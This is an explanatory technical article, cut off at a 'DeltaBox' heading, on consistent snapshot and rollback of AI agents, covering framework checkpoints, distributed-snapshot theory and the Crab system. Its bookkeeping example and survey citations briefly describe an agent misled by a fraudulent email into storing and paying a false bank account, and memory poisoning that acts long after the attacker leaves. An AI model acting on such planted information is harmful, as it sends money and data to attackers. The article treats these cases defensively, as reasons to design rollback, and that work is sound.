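# Consistent snapshot and rollback of AI agents across weights, memory and environment

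## What has to be restored when an agent is taken back to an earlier state?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as reading and writing files, running programs, querying databases and sending messages. When an agent fails or does damage, its operator (the person or company running it) may want to return it to an earlier state. This requires a *snapshot*, also called a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of some part of the agent's state at one point in time. *Rollback* means restoring the agent, or part of it, from a snapshot and continuing from there.

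An agent's state includes everything that affects what it does next: the model, the conversation so far, notes from earlier sessions, and files and databases. These sit on different machines, change at different times, and partly belong to other companies. Researchers in distributed computing have worked on a similar problem since the 1970s, for groups of computers that exchange messages, but the work on agents is still at an early stage. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep state between sessions, sorted 435 works by the operations on stored state they cover. Of these, 269 covered retrieving state and 27 covered rolling it back.

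### The parts of an agent's state

The *weights* are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it turns input text into output. Most operators do not hold the weights themselves but send requests to a model run by a provider, which decides how long the model stays available. The AI developer Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, and every request to the model fails after the retirement date. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, so an agent built on that model can no longer run from a snapshot taken that October, at least on the platforms Anthropic operates. The company has committed to preserving the weights of old models and hopes to offer them again at some point, but this does little to help an operator who needs one now.

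A named version of a hosted model usually stays fixed, but some products replace their models quickly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains all the weights of its Composer model on users' reactions and ships a new version as often as every five hours.

Operators who run an open model on their own machines can copy the weights like any other file. They can also keep the original weights fixed and train an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights added to the model (LoRA is the usual kind). Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, ran small models this way over simulated periods of work lasting up to a year. The agent did 30 tasks a day, a judge picked the attempts worth learning from, and a training run each night updated the adapter, which the agent used the next morning. The base model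 never changed and everything the agent learned was in the adapter, so an operator who uses this design and keeps each night's adapter file can restore the model from any earlier day.

The *context* is the text the model is currently working from, including its instructions, the conversation and the results of its tools. It grows with every *turn*, an exchange in which the model answers, its tool calls run, and the results return to it. The model keeps nothing between requests, so Anthropic's coding agent sends the full context again each time, as *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains. The context is the easiest part of the agent to save because the operator's own software already holds it as text.

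Rereading the whole text at each turn would be slow, so the machine that serves the model keeps a *KV cache*, the intermediate results for text the model has already read. A KV cache is valid only for the weights that computed it, so each Claude model has its own. With a hosted model, the cache sits on the provider's servers and soon disappears. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a standard lifetime of five minutes, or an hour for a higher price. A rollback doesn't require a saved cache, because the same weights can rebuild it from the same text, though this makes one turn slower and more expensive. Going back a few turns in a live conversation may not even require rebuilding, because the remaining text is the start of the text already cached.

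An agent's *memory* is the set of records it stores outside its context and retrieves in later sessions, such as facts about customers, users' preferences, and learned skills written as text. The agent may write to memory many times a day. The operator usually controls the store and can copy it, but the store often serves more than one conversation. LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, therefore keeps two separate systems. *Persistence*, a guide from LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, calls them checkpointers, which save the state of a single conversation thread, and stores, which hold preferences and facts for all threads. Rolling a shared store back to Monday would also remove everything other conversations have added since then.

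The *environment* consists of the files, running programs and databases that the agent works on and its operator controls. It can change with every tool call, and also between calls, because programs keep running and people edit files. The operator can copy all of it. Files are easy to copy, but a running program is harder because its state includes whatever it holds in the computer's working memory (RAM).

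Everything the operator cannot restore belongs to the *outside world*, including other firms' services, banks, mailboxes and people. It changes all the time, and no snapshot of it exists. Whether a system belongs to the environment or the outside world depends on who controls it, regardless of the technology. A company's own ledger database is part of the environment, while its bank's database is part of the outside world, even though it may run on identical software. Ding and colleagues point out that payments and messages often have no literal undo because the agent no longer owns the result once it has sent them.

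### What existing systems restore

The *recovery boundary* separates the state that a rollback restores from the state it does not. The term comes from *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a security study of rollback in agent systems. The study models an agent as a set *P* of parts that change independently, and a snapshot records a subset *K* of them. A rollback returns the parts in *K* to their saved states. A part outside *K* may keep its current state, restart from an older one, or be restored from another source. The outside world stays as it is, even when *K* includes every part of the agent.

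Wu and colleagues examined twelve systems, found three kinds of recovery boundary and described five of the systems in detail.

LangGraph and CrewAI save framework state, which is what the agent-building software itself keeps track of. LangGraph runs an agent as a graph of steps and, at the end of each round of steps, saves a snapshot of the messages, the intermediate results and the list of what should run next. CrewAI, which coordinates several agents with different roles, saves by default whenever a task finishes. Its snapshots include the agents' memory, which LangGraph leaves in a separate store, so two systems that both save framework state can differ on whether their snapshots include memory. According to CrewAI's documentation, guardrails (checks on an agent's output) survive a restore if the developer wrote them as text, but not if they were written as program functions. CrewAI warns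 about this when it writes the snapshot, but the restored agents run without those guardrails unless the developer puts them back.

Cline, a coding agent that works inside a code editor, and Hermes, a general-purpose agent from Nous Research, save workspace files. Both keep a "shadow" repository, a second version history that leaves the user's own history untouched. Cline takes a snapshot after each file edit or command. The user can then restore the files, the conversation, or both, and Cline's *Checkpoints* recommends restoring only the files when the conversation was productive but the code went wrong. Cline deliberately allows this mismatch between conversation and files, which is often useful to a programmer who watches the result.

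If the user has turned snapshots on, Hermes takes one before it changes files. Its rollback restores the project's files but undoes only the latest turn of the conversation, however old the snapshot is. By default, it skips any file that the user has edited since Hermes last wrote it, as Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* explains. This protects the user's work, but the restored folder may combine files from two different times.

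E2B rents out sandboxes, which are isolated cloud computers where agents can run programs. Its snapshot is the broadest of the five and saves all the files, the contents of RAM and the running programs. The operator goes back by starting a new sandbox from the snapshot. E2B's *Sandbox snapshots* warns that taking a snapshot briefly pauses the sandbox and drops every open connection. The snapshot includes the conversation and the agent's memory only if the operator keeps them in the sandbox, and many agents run their framework elsewhere and use the sandbox only for tools.

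| System | Kind of boundary | Restores | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Framework state | Conversation, intermediate results, pending steps | Long-term memory store, files, running programs |
| CrewAI | Framework state | Task progress, outputs, agents' memory | Files, running programs, checks written as functions |
| Cline | Workspace files | Project files, conversation, or both | Running programs, installed software, files outside the project |
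| Hermes | Workspace files | Project files, latest turn | Older turns, files over 10 MB, running programs, files outside the project |
| E2B | Whole sandbox | Files, RAM, running programs | Conversation and memory kept elsewhere, open connections |

No row includes the weights, because none of these snapshots is designed to capture them. A snapshot of an E2B sandbox would include a model running inside it, but not a hosted model that the agent calls. Nous Research says the 10 MB file limit in Hermes is partly meant to keep model weights out of the snapshots. Leaving out the weights was reasonable when a deployed model stayed the same for months, but it leaves a gap for agents whose adapters change every night.

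Saving a part does not guarantee that a rollback will restore it, either. Replit, an online service for building apps with an agent, includes files, conversation, agent memory and database contents in each snapshot. But a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user ticks an extra option, which covers only the development copy. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, the user has to restore the production database, which real customers use, separately. The default makes sense because customers may have placed orders since the snapshot, but it leaves older code running on newer data. Such gaps are common. Wu and colleagues found that in about two thirds of 1,735 test runs, internal state that mattered to the task came back in the wrong version.

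### An example: the bookkeeping agent

Suppose a company runs its bookkeeping agent on an open model with an adapter. The company numbers each version of the adapter, the agent's memory and the workspace folder, which holds the payment file and the ledger.

| Time | Event | Adapter | Memory | Workspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The working day starts | 7 | 412 | 88 |
| Monday 10:00 | Misled by a fraudulent email, the agent stores a false bank account for a supplier | 7 | 413 | 88 |
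| Monday 10:05 | The agent edits the payment file | 7 | 413 | 89 |
| Monday 10:10 | The agent pays 4,000 euros | 7 | 413 | 89 |
| Monday night | The company trains a new adapter on Monday's transcripts | 8 | 413 | 89 |
| Tuesday | The company discovers the fraud | 8 | 413 | 89 |

If the company restores only the files, workspace 88 has the supplier's correct account, but memory 413 still has the false one, and the agent will probably copy it into the payment file when the supplier's next invoice arrives. If the company restores only memory 412, the notes are right but the payment file is wrong, so any program that reads the file will send money to the fraudster. Restoring only the conversation to 09:00 is arguably worse than either, because it removes the email and the payment from the context but leaves the false account in both the memory and the file, with nothing to mark it as suspect.

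A snapshot of the whole sandbox from 09:00 would restore the files together with the programs that were using them. Memory 413 would still survive if the memory store runs on another server, and adapter 8 would stay in use. It is hard to tell whether adapter 8 has absorbed the false account, since one transcript among many may leave hardly any trace. But an operator cannot find a fact in the weights and delete it like a database row, so even after clean memory is restored, the adapter may still hold the false account. Restoring adapter 7 rules that out, but it does not correct the memory or the file.

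Adapter 7, memory 412, workspace 88 and the 09:00 context fit together because they all existed at the same time on Monday morning. Other combinations can fit too, and distributed computing provides a formal test for that. But restoring all four does not reverse the payment. The 4,000 euros have left the company's bank account, and the restored agent has no record of paying them. Its ledger shows the supplier's invoice as open, so it would probably pay the invoice again.

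### Reasons for rolling back

The right snapshot to restore depends on what went wrong. After a crash, the saved state is still good, so the operator wants the most recent snapshot. Frameworks routinely handle this case. LangChain, for example, describes restarting a LangGraph agent from the last successful step, without rerunning steps that had already finished alongside the failed one.

Recovering from an agent's mistake calls for a snapshot taken before it. Cline's users return to one when the agent has broken working code, and E2B suggests taking one before a risky operation, such as changing a database's structure. Mistakes seem to be frequent. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of enterprises in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action and 42% reported lost revenue from agent failures, though the survey's sponsor, Kore.ai, sells agents.

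Tampering is harder to date. Someone outside the company plants false information, as in the email example, and the agent stores it like anything else. Ding and colleagues describe poisoned memories that take effect long after the attacker's session has ended. By then the recent snapshots all contain the false information, and the operator has to find out when the agent stored it before choosing a snapshot.

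The remaining reason to roll back an agent is a bad model update, in which case the operator may want to restore the weights and keep everything else. Jackson and colleagues concede that a new version of Composer can be worse than the last in unexpected ways, and Cursor runs a set of tests on each version before releasing it. In one of Kongsilp's experiments, the judge wrongly counted users' polite thanks as signs of success, and three of five agents collapsed after one night of training on the resulting lessons. The bookkeeping agent's trouble began with tampering at 10:00 on Monday, but since the overnight training run it may also have a bad model update.

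## When do separately saved parts form one consistent state?

An operator can copy the bookkeeping agent's adapter, memory and workspace without error and still end up with copies that are inconsistent with one another. Scheduling all the copies for the same time, say 10:00, does not guarantee consistency, because the parts sit on different machines whose clocks never agree exactly. Suppose the memory server's clock is two seconds behind, so it takes its 10:00 snapshot two seconds after the workspace server. If, within those two seconds, the agent edits a file and then stores a note that the edit is done, the saved memory contains the note but the saved workspace lacks the edit. Researchers in distributed computing therefore define consistency by cause and effect, without relying on clocks.

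### Happened-before

The definition goes back to 1978. Lamport, in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, describes a system as a set of *processes*. Each process goes through its own events one at a time, and the processes communicate by sending messages. An event *a* *happened before* an event *b*, written *a* → *b*, if one of these conditions holds:

1. *a* and *b* belong to the same process, and *a* comes first.
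2. *a* is the sending of a message, and *b* is the receipt of that message.
3. There is an event *c* such that *a* → *c* and *c* → *b*.

Two events are *concurrent* if neither happened before the other. They can be hours apart on the clock, but no chain of messages leads from one to the other, so neither can have influenced the other.

*Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (Ben-Zvi, 2011) explains that *a* cannot have caused *b* unless *a* happened before *b*. Even then, *a* is only a potential cause, because *b* might have occurred anyway.

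Lamport also shows how to number events consistently with this order. Each process keeps a counter that it raises between events, and it attaches the current value to every message. The receiver makes sure its own counter is above that value. Whenever *a* → *b*, *a* then has the lower number, but a lower number alone does not prove that one event happened before another.

Lamport notes that even a single computer is a distributed system if one treats its processor, memory units and input-output channels as separate processes. Wu and colleagues apply this idea to agents. They treat the main agent, its conversation, its tools and its workspace as processes, along with any *subagents*, which are helper agents that the main agent starts for part of a task.

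Long-term memory and weights also fit the scheme. A stored record is a message from the agent to the memory store, and it becomes a message back when the agent retrieves it. Training data are a slow message, because the bookkeeping agent produces its transcripts during the day and they reach the adapter at night.

### Testing the bookkeeping agent

A *cut* is a choice of one saved state for each part. In a *consistent cut*, no effect appears without its cause. Wu and colleagues state this condition formally. Let *H* be the set of events that the saved states reflect. The cut is consistent if, for every event *b* in *H*, every event *a* in a captured part with *a* → *b* is also in *H*.

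A saved state already reflects everything that happened earlier in its own part, so only messages between parts can break the condition. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002), the standard overview of the field, therefore requires only that if one process's state reflects receiving a message, the sender's state reflects sending it. A message that breaks this rule is an *orphan message*. A message that one part has sent but the other has not yet received is *in transit*. It causes no inconsistency, but the recovery system may have to deliver it after the rollback.

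In the bookkeeping example, the changes form a single chain. The agent stores the false account (memory 413), the store confirms the write, and the agent then edits the payment file (workspace 89). The transcripts of both steps go into the training run that produces adapter 8. With two versions of each part, four of the eight possible combinations are consistent.

| Adapter | Memory | Workspace | Consistent? | Reason |
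|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 412 | 88 | Yes | The state on Monday at 09:00 |
| 7 | 413 | 88 | Yes | The state on Monday at 10:02 |
| 7 | 413 | 89 | Yes | The state on Monday afternoon |
| 8 | 413 | 89 | Yes | The state on Tuesday |
| 7 | 412 | 89 | No | The file edit is there, but the earlier memory record is missing |
| 8 | 412 | 89 | No | The adapter and the file both come after a record that is missing |
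| 8 | 413 | 88 | No | The adapter comes from a transcript of a file edit that is missing |
| 8 | 412 | 88 | No | The adapter comes from a transcript of two changes that are both missing |

Restoring only the memory pairs memory 412 with workspace 89. This pair is inconsistent because the agent waited for the store's confirmation before editing the file. If the agent had sent the record and edited the file without waiting, the record's arrival and the file edit would be concurrent. Memory 412 and workspace 89 could then belong to a consistent cut, with the record still in transit.

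Existing agent snapshots don't cover weights, so restoring one would likely combine adapter 8 with memory 412 and workspace 88. This combination fails the test because the adapter was trained on transcripts of events that are missing from the history of the restored memory and workspace. The test treats every event that could have affected the adapter as if it did, so it also rejects some harmless combinations.

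The combination of adapter 7, memory 413 and workspace 88 passes the consistency test even though it contains the false record, because it is an accurate copy of the agent at 10:02 on Monday. Consistency means only that the parts belong to one possible history, and that history may include a mistake or an attack. The operator needs other evidence to decide which of the four consistent states is good.

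Inconsistency is not always a fault, and Cline's users sometimes choose it. It is more dangerous when the agent resumes unsupervised. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an agent patches a vulnerable file, tests it and notes in its conversation that the tests passed. If a rollback restores the unpatched file but keeps the note, the agent may submit the vulnerable file without retesting it.

The formal condition covers only captured parts, so a snapshot of a single part always passes. If the company restores only workspace 88 on Tuesday, the snapshot passes, but the agent resumes with adapter 8, memory 413 and workspace 88, a combination that fails. An operator should therefore apply the condition to all the parts the agent will resume with, including those the rollback doesn't change.

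A rollback must also cover data waiting for a later job. Suppose the company notices the fraud on Monday afternoon and restores the 09:00 state, but leaves the morning's transcripts in the folder for the nightly training run. That night the adapter receives an orphan message, because it trains on transcripts of a morning that the restored agent never had. The payment creates a similar problem outside the company. If the bank counted as one of the parts, even the 09:00 state would be inconsistent, because the bank has received a payment order that the restored agent has not sent.

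### The Chandy-Lamport algorithm

An operator also needs a way to take consistent snapshots of a running system, preferably without stopping it. The classic method comes from Chandy and Lamport's *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), which compares the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds. The scene is too wide for one picture, the photographers cannot all take their pictures at the same instant, and they cannot make the birds hold still.

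Parts saved at different times may not form a consistent state. For example, two processes, *p* and *q*, might pass a single token back and forth. If the snapshot captures *p* while it holds the token, and the channel from *p* to *q* after *p* has sent it, the snapshot contains two tokens. If it captures the channel while it is still empty, and *p* after the token has left, the snapshot may contain none. The saved state of a channel therefore has to match the saved states of the processes at both ends. If *p*'s saved state reflects sending *n* messages and *q*'s reflects receiving *m*, the saved channel must contain exactly messages *m* + 1 to *n*.

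The algorithm achieves this with *markers*, special messages that have no effect on the work itself:

1. Any process can start. It records its own state and then sends a marker on each of its outgoing channels, before it sends anything else there.
2. A process that receives its first marker records its own state before it accepts further messages from that channel. It records the channel as empty and sends markers on all its outgoing channels.
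3. When a marker arrives at a process that has already recorded its state, the process records that channel as the list of messages that came in after it recorded its state and before the marker.
4. Once every process has received a marker on every incoming channel, the recording is complete and the system can collect the pieces.

The method requires channels that lose no messages and deliver them in the order sent. The marker separates messages sent before the sender saved its state from those sent after. If a later message overtook the marker, the receiver's saved state could include that message while the sender's did not, making it an orphan. Where channels do not preserve order, a system can attach the marker to every message sent after the snapshot, as Elnozahy and colleagues describe.

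The result can be a state that never existed. Chandy and Lamport show this with two processes that exchange messages *M* and *M′*. The letters A to D stand for the processes' internal states.

| Moment | State of *p* | State of *q* | In transit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | C | Nothing |
| *p* has sent *M* | B | C | *M* |
| *q* has sent *M′* | B | D | *M* and *M′* |
| *p* has received *M′* | A | D | *M* |
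| **Recorded snapshot** | A | D | *M′* |

Process *p* records state A at the start and sends a marker just ahead of *M*. The marker reaches *q* only after the last event, so *q* records state D. *q* also records the channel from *p* as empty, because *M* is still behind the marker. *p* received *M′* after recording its own state and before *q*'s marker arrived, so it records *M′* as in transit. The recorded global state, shown in the last row of the table, matches none of the rows above it.

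The snapshot is still usable because the sending of *M* and the sending of *M′* are concurrent. If *q* had sent *M′* first, neither process could have detected the difference, and the state right after that step would have been the recorded one. Chandy and Lamport prove that such a reordering always exists. An event is prerecording if it happens before its process records its state, and postrecording if it happens after. Wherever a postrecording event comes immediately before a prerecording one in the real sequence, the proof swaps them. The two events belong to different processes, and they cannot be the sending and receipt of the same message, because a marker would have arrived before that message. Swapping them therefore affects nothing else. Repeated swaps produce a valid sequence that passes through the recorded state and ends in the same state as the real one.

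This is enough for a rollback, because the system resumes from a state it could have reached in normal operation, and everything it does from there is a valid continuation.

### Coordinated snapshots, independent snapshots and logs

Some recovery systems work without markers. Elnozahy and colleagues group recovery systems by how processes time their snapshots and whether the system also keeps a log.

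With *coordinated snapshots*, the parts save their states together. In the simplest version, a coordinator sends a request to every process, and each one stops, waits until no messages are in transit, saves a provisional snapshot and reports back. When all have reported, the coordinator tells them to make the snapshots permanent and continue. The Chandy-Lamport algorithm coordinates snapshots without stopping the processes. Roughly synchronized clocks can also replace the coordinator if every process saves at an agreed time and then sends nothing for longer than the clocks can differ. This would solve the problem of the slow memory server. Coordination makes recovery simple because the latest snapshots always form a consistent state, and the system only has to keep one per process. However, every part has to take part in every snapshot.

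With *independent snapshots*, each part saves when convenient, and the system looks for a consistent set of saves only after a failure. Many agent deployments probably work this way without anyone having chosen it. For example, the framework saves after each step, the editor before each file change, and the training job once a night. The risk is the *domino effect*, a term from a 1975 paper by the computer scientist Brian Randell. In *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, Randell and Xu (2025) explain that a single error can make several interacting processes lose all their ability to recover.

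Suppose an agent framework saves its state at 09:00, 09:20 and 09:40, and a memory service saves at 09:10, 09:30 and 09:50. In every ten-minute gap, the agent stores a new note and retrieves a record that another conversation has just added. At 10:00 the framework crashes and returns to 09:40. The 09:50 memory snapshot contains a note that the restored agent has not yet written, so the memory has to go back to 09:30. But the agent's 09:40 state includes a record that reached the memory after 09:30, so the agent has to go back to 09:20. The 09:30 memory then contains a note from after 09:20, and the rollback continues to the start of the day, losing all the work even though all six snapshots are intact.

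Independent snapshots are safer if the system records dependencies as they arise. Each message carries its sender's identity and the number of the sender's latest snapshot interval, and the receiver stores both. After a failure, a program can follow these links from the failed part to find the *recovery line*, the most recent set of snapshots that form a consistent state. An agent system would need to record which memory version and files each edit depended on, and which transcripts were used to train each adapter. The operator can use this record to determine how far to roll back, but it does not prevent the domino effect.

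A compromise between the two designs prevents the domino effect by numbering the snapshots and attaching the sender's current number to every message. A part that receives a higher number than its own must take a snapshot before it processes the message. Snapshots with the same number then form a consistent state, but busy parts may have to take many extra snapshots.

*Logging with replay* combines snapshots with a record of every unpredictable event that happened after them. The system restores a snapshot and replays the recorded events in their original order, which recreates the state just before the failure. This works only if the system can identify every such event and record enough to repeat it, and if everything between those events is deterministic. Elnozahy and colleagues call this the piecewise deterministic assumption.

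The assumption holds better for some parts of an agent than for others. A model's output is usually partly random, so the same context can produce different answers. But the framework can log the text of each answer, along with the users' messages and the tools' results, and rebuild the context from this log without calling the model again. Programs in the workspace are harder to replay because their results may depend on exact timing, the date or a website that has since changed. Elnozahy and colleagues warn that a system that logs only messages cannot replay a run that also depended on other unpredictable events, such as hardware interrupts.

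Logging systems also differ in when they write the log. A *pessimistic* system records each event in storage that survives a crash before the event can affect anything else. This slows normal work, but after a crash only the failed part has to recover. An *optimistic* system writes the log in the background. It runs faster, but a crash can destroy the latest entries, and then every part that depended on those events also has to roll back. A *causal* system attaches the entries it has not yet stored to its outgoing messages, so any part affected by an event also has a record of that event.

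Logging suits systems that often interact with the outside world, because a log can recreate the exact state from which a system sent something. These systems must satisfy *output commit*, which means that a system must not release an output until it can guarantee that it will never roll back to a point before that output. But replaying a log also reproduces mistakes. If the bookkeeping company replayed all of Monday, it would recreate memory 413, so it would have to stop the replay before the fraudulent email.

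### The pause between turns

Saving a single agent is much simpler than these designs suggest, because between turns no messages are in transit among its parts. The operator can copy the parts one after another, in any order, as long as the next turn doesn't start until the last copy is finished. This is the simplest form of the coordinated design, with the agent framework as coordinator. Wu and colleagues leave messages in transit out of their model because the agent systems they studied save at such coarse boundaries and store any pending work in the framework's state.

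The cut is this easy only if everything stops between turns, and background jobs often keep running. Suppose the bookkeeping agent starts a script that matches thousands of invoices with bank records and then ends its turn. The script keeps writing while the snapshot software copies the folder. If the software copies the ledger a few seconds before the summary file, the saved summary may count entries that the saved ledger lacks. The nightly training run is also a background job and continues when the conversation pauses.

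Subagents cause a different difficulty because the main agent may be between turns while a subagent is in the middle of one, and a subagent may have sent a result that the main agent has not yet read. Markers could handle both cases if the set of processes stayed the same, but agents often start and dismiss subagents. Nakamura, Kim and colleagues (2021) point out in *A cooperative partial snapshot algorithm for checkpoint-rollback recovery* that the Chandy-Lamport algorithm is correct only if no process joins or leaves. The algorithm also requires many extra messages in large systems because every channel needs a marker.

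Nakamura and colleagues use *partial snapshots*, which cover only the processes that have exchanged messages, directly or through others. Each process keeps a list of its contacts. The process that starts the snapshot sends markers to its contacts, which pass them on to theirs, until the group is complete. A new process can join at any time, but a process may leave only after taking a snapshot. If two processes start snapshots at once and their groups overlap, they have to coordinate so that the results are consistent. The same rules would suit a main agent and its subagents if each subagent saves its state before it shuts down.

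Shared databases are the hardest of the three because other agents and employees can use them at any time. Pausing one agent does not pause the others, and an operator can rarely stop a whole company to take a snapshot. Events can also affect each other through channels the system does not record. In Lamport's example, a person enters a request on one computer, then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a second request there. The system may order the second request before the first because it has no record of the call.

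The same can happen in the bookkeeping company. The agent enters a supplier's discount in the shared database, an employee sees it and tells a colleague, and the colleague has a purchasing agent approve an order. If the company then restores the database to a time before the discount, the order relies on a price that is no longer there. A test based on recorded messages would not detect the problem. Lamport suggests two remedies. People can pass on a timestamp with the information, so that the system can put the events in the right sequence, or the computers can use physical clocks accurate enough that a later event always gets a later time. Such clocks work here because a conversation between colleagues takes far longer than the time difference between two well-synchronized machines.

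### Crash-consistent and application-consistent snapshots

A similar problem exists inside a single machine. In the lecture slides *Global States*, Blanton (2021) notes that file system snapshots and database checkpoints must be logically instantaneous, which a single system can usually simulate. But a program often keeps recent data in RAM before writing it to disk, so even a perfect copy of the disk may lack that data.

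A *crash-consistent* snapshot contains what the disk held at one instant, as if the power had failed, so it lacks anything that was only in RAM. Most databases can recover from such a snapshot because they write each change to a log first and use the log on restart to complete or discard unfinished transactions. A program that writes ordinary files usually has no such log and may find a half-written file when it restarts.

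An *application-consistent* snapshot avoids this. The snapshot software signals programs to finish their current operations and write their data to disk, then copies the disk and lets them continue. This takes longer and works only with programs that support it.

The difference between crash-consistent and application-consistent snapshots matters even when the cut is causally consistent. Suppose a script in the bookkeeping agent's workspace enters an invoice in the ledger and then adds a line to the payment file. A crash-consistent snapshot taken between the two writes contains the ledger entry but not the payment line. No effect appears without its cause, so the cut is consistent, but the two files don't match, and after a restart the script may be unable to determine whether it still has to add the payment. An application-consistent snapshot would have been taken after both writes. If the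 two files are on separate disks and the operator copies the ledger's disk first, two crash-consistent snapshots may not form a consistent cut, because the second can contain a payment line for an invoice that is missing from the first.

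## How can the conversation, files, running programs and databases be captured at one moment?

The pause between turns is a good moment to copy an agent's parts, but copying all of them at every pause is slow. Many systems therefore save only the conversation, or the conversation and the files. *Crab* (Wu, Chang et al., 2026) measured how often an agent can still finish its task after such a partial restore. The researchers took 50 tasks that the agent had solved in an undisturbed run from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent types commands into a Linux terminal. They then caused one failure at a random point in each task and tried several ways of recovering.

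| Recovery method | Tasks solved, recorded run replayed | Tasks solved, live model |
|---|---|---|
| Start the task over | 100% | 100% |
| Restore the conversation only | 6% | 28% |
| Restore the conversation and the files | 48% | 34% |

In the replay, the restored sandbox received the commands from the original run, whether or not they still made sense. In the live test, the model read the results after the failure and chose its own commands.

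When only the conversation is restored, the agent has a record of files that no longer exist. The recorded commands then nearly always fail, but a live model can notice that the files are missing and recreate them, which probably explains why it did better. When the files were restored too, only the running programs were missing, such as a server the agent had started some turns earlier. The live model then solved 17 tasks, and the replay solved 24. The replay ran the commands anyway and often still produced the right result. A live model may notice that something is missing and try to repair it, and Wu, Chang and colleagues explain that these repairs can take the environment further from its original course. The difference is small, and chance may account for part of it. But random variation in the model's answers can't explain the failures themselves, since the live model solved every task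 when it started over.

However, starting over repeats all the earlier work. It multiplied the median time per task by 1.81 in the replay and by 1.55 with the live model.

Both partial restores create an inconsistent cut. The conversation reports that the server is running, but the restored sandbox contains no server.

### Crab: saving only what a turn has changed

Files can be saved quickly because some file systems use *copy-on-write*, which lets them take a snapshot without copying any data. When a program later changes a file, the file system writes the new data to a new place on the disk and keeps the old data for the snapshot. With ZFS, one such file system, a snapshot took at most 22 milliseconds (ms) in the Crab tests.

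Running programs take longer to save. The usual Linux tool, CRIU, freezes a program and writes its memory, open files and other state to disk, so the time grows with the amount of memory in use. Saving 16 programs of 128 MB each at once took 1.3 seconds, and saving 64 programs of 1 GB each took 47 seconds. Such loads are realistic because operators put many sandboxes on one machine. With 100 sandboxes and a median turn of 3.34 seconds, saving everything after every turn would require about 17 snapshots per second.

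Most turns don't need a snapshot, because the agent only reads a file or lists a folder. It is hard to tell which turns those are from the tool calls alone. About 60% of the calls in the recorded runs were shell commands, and a command such as `python script.py` can do anything. Crab therefore ignores the wording of the command and observes its effects on the operating system:

1. A proxy sits between the agent and the model and passes on the messages in both directions. When the agent sends a request to the model, its tool calls have finished, so the turn is over.
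2. The proxy forwards the request immediately and then asks an inspection program what the turn has changed.
3. The inspection program uses eBPF, a way of running small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), to record changes to files. It also checks which programs have started or ended and which have written to their memory since the last snapshot. It counts only lasting changes, so a helper program that has already exited doesn't matter.
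4. Depending on the result, Crab saves nothing, the files, the running programs, or both. It does this while the model is still working on its answer.
5. If the answer arrives before the snapshot is complete, the proxy holds it back and moves that snapshot to the front of the queue.

The last step ensures that the previous state is safely saved before a new turn begins. This delays the agent only when saving takes longer than the model takes to answer.

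A full restore point may combine copies from different turns. Suppose Crab saves files and programs after turn 0, and turn 1 changes only files. The restore point for turn 1 then consists of the new copy of the files and the turn 0 copy of the programs. This is still a consistent cut because the programs have not changed since turn 0. Crab makes a restore point available only after it has a complete pair, so a crash during saving can't leave a mismatched one.

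The agent's own program can run inside the sandbox, as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does in these tests. Its memory changes at almost every turn, so tracking it would require a slow snapshot each time. Crab doesn't track it, so a restore may combine files from turn 3 with an agent whose memory stops at turn 2. If turn 3 added a line to a file, the agent would add the same line again. To prevent this, Crab uses logging with replay for this part of the agent. The proxy keeps every earlier request and answer. When the restored agent repeats an old request, the proxy replies from its records and skips the action, until the agent has caught up with the files.

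If the agent runs outside the sandbox, a sandbox crash can interrupt a command. The restored sandbox has no trace of that command, so the proxy sends it again and the agent gets no sign of the crash. This is safe for a command that affects only the sandbox, but one that had already sent an email would send it again.

For the main evaluation, Wu, Chang and colleagues used three agents, each with 100 tasks it had already solved. They replayed the recorded runs with one crash per task. SWE-agent worked on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software.

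| Agent and benchmark | Correct with conversation only | Correct with conversation and files | Correct with Crab | Turns Crab skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Terminal-Bench | 13% | 28% | 100% | 87% |
| iFlow CLI, Terminal-Bench | 8% | 42% | 100% | 70% |
| SWE-agent, SWE-bench | 9% | 100% | 100% | 75% |

Saving the conversation and files was enough on SWE-bench because agents there rarely leave programs running and only the final code change is graded. An operator whose agent only edits documents may not need to save running programs either.

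With one crash per task and 96 sandboxes on the machine, Crab took at most 1.9% longer than a baseline run with no crashes or snapshots. Restarting a task from the beginning after its crash took up to 1.67 times as long as that baseline. Saving everything after every turn took up to 3.78 times as long, because the sandboxes competed for the same disks.

The dangerous error for a system like Crab is to miss a change and skip a snapshot it needed. The researchers labelled 2,063 turns by hand and found no missed changes, though all the turns came from a single agent. In 2.3% of the turns that left the files unchanged, Crab took an unnecessary file snapshot, which adds little overhead.

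Wu, Chang and colleagues also used two recorded runs, without a live agent, to estimate what agents could gain by calling rollback themselves. In both runs, Claude Opus 4.6 had spent much of its effort undoing its own mistakes, and the researchers replaced each clean-up with a rollback that takes one second. In one run, the task was to start a virtual machine (a simulated computer), and a program that the agent could not stop blocked a network port for about three minutes. Rollback would have cut the total time from 434 to 307 seconds, or 29%. In the other run, the agent sorted 17 documents wrongly three times and moved them back each time. Rollback would have saved only 3% of the time, but the clean-ups accounted for 36% of the text the run added to the context. Both estimates depend on the agent noticing its mistake at the same step, choosing the right snapshot and then continuing exactly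 as it did in the recording, which a live agent might not do.

### DeltaBox: making each snapshot cheaper

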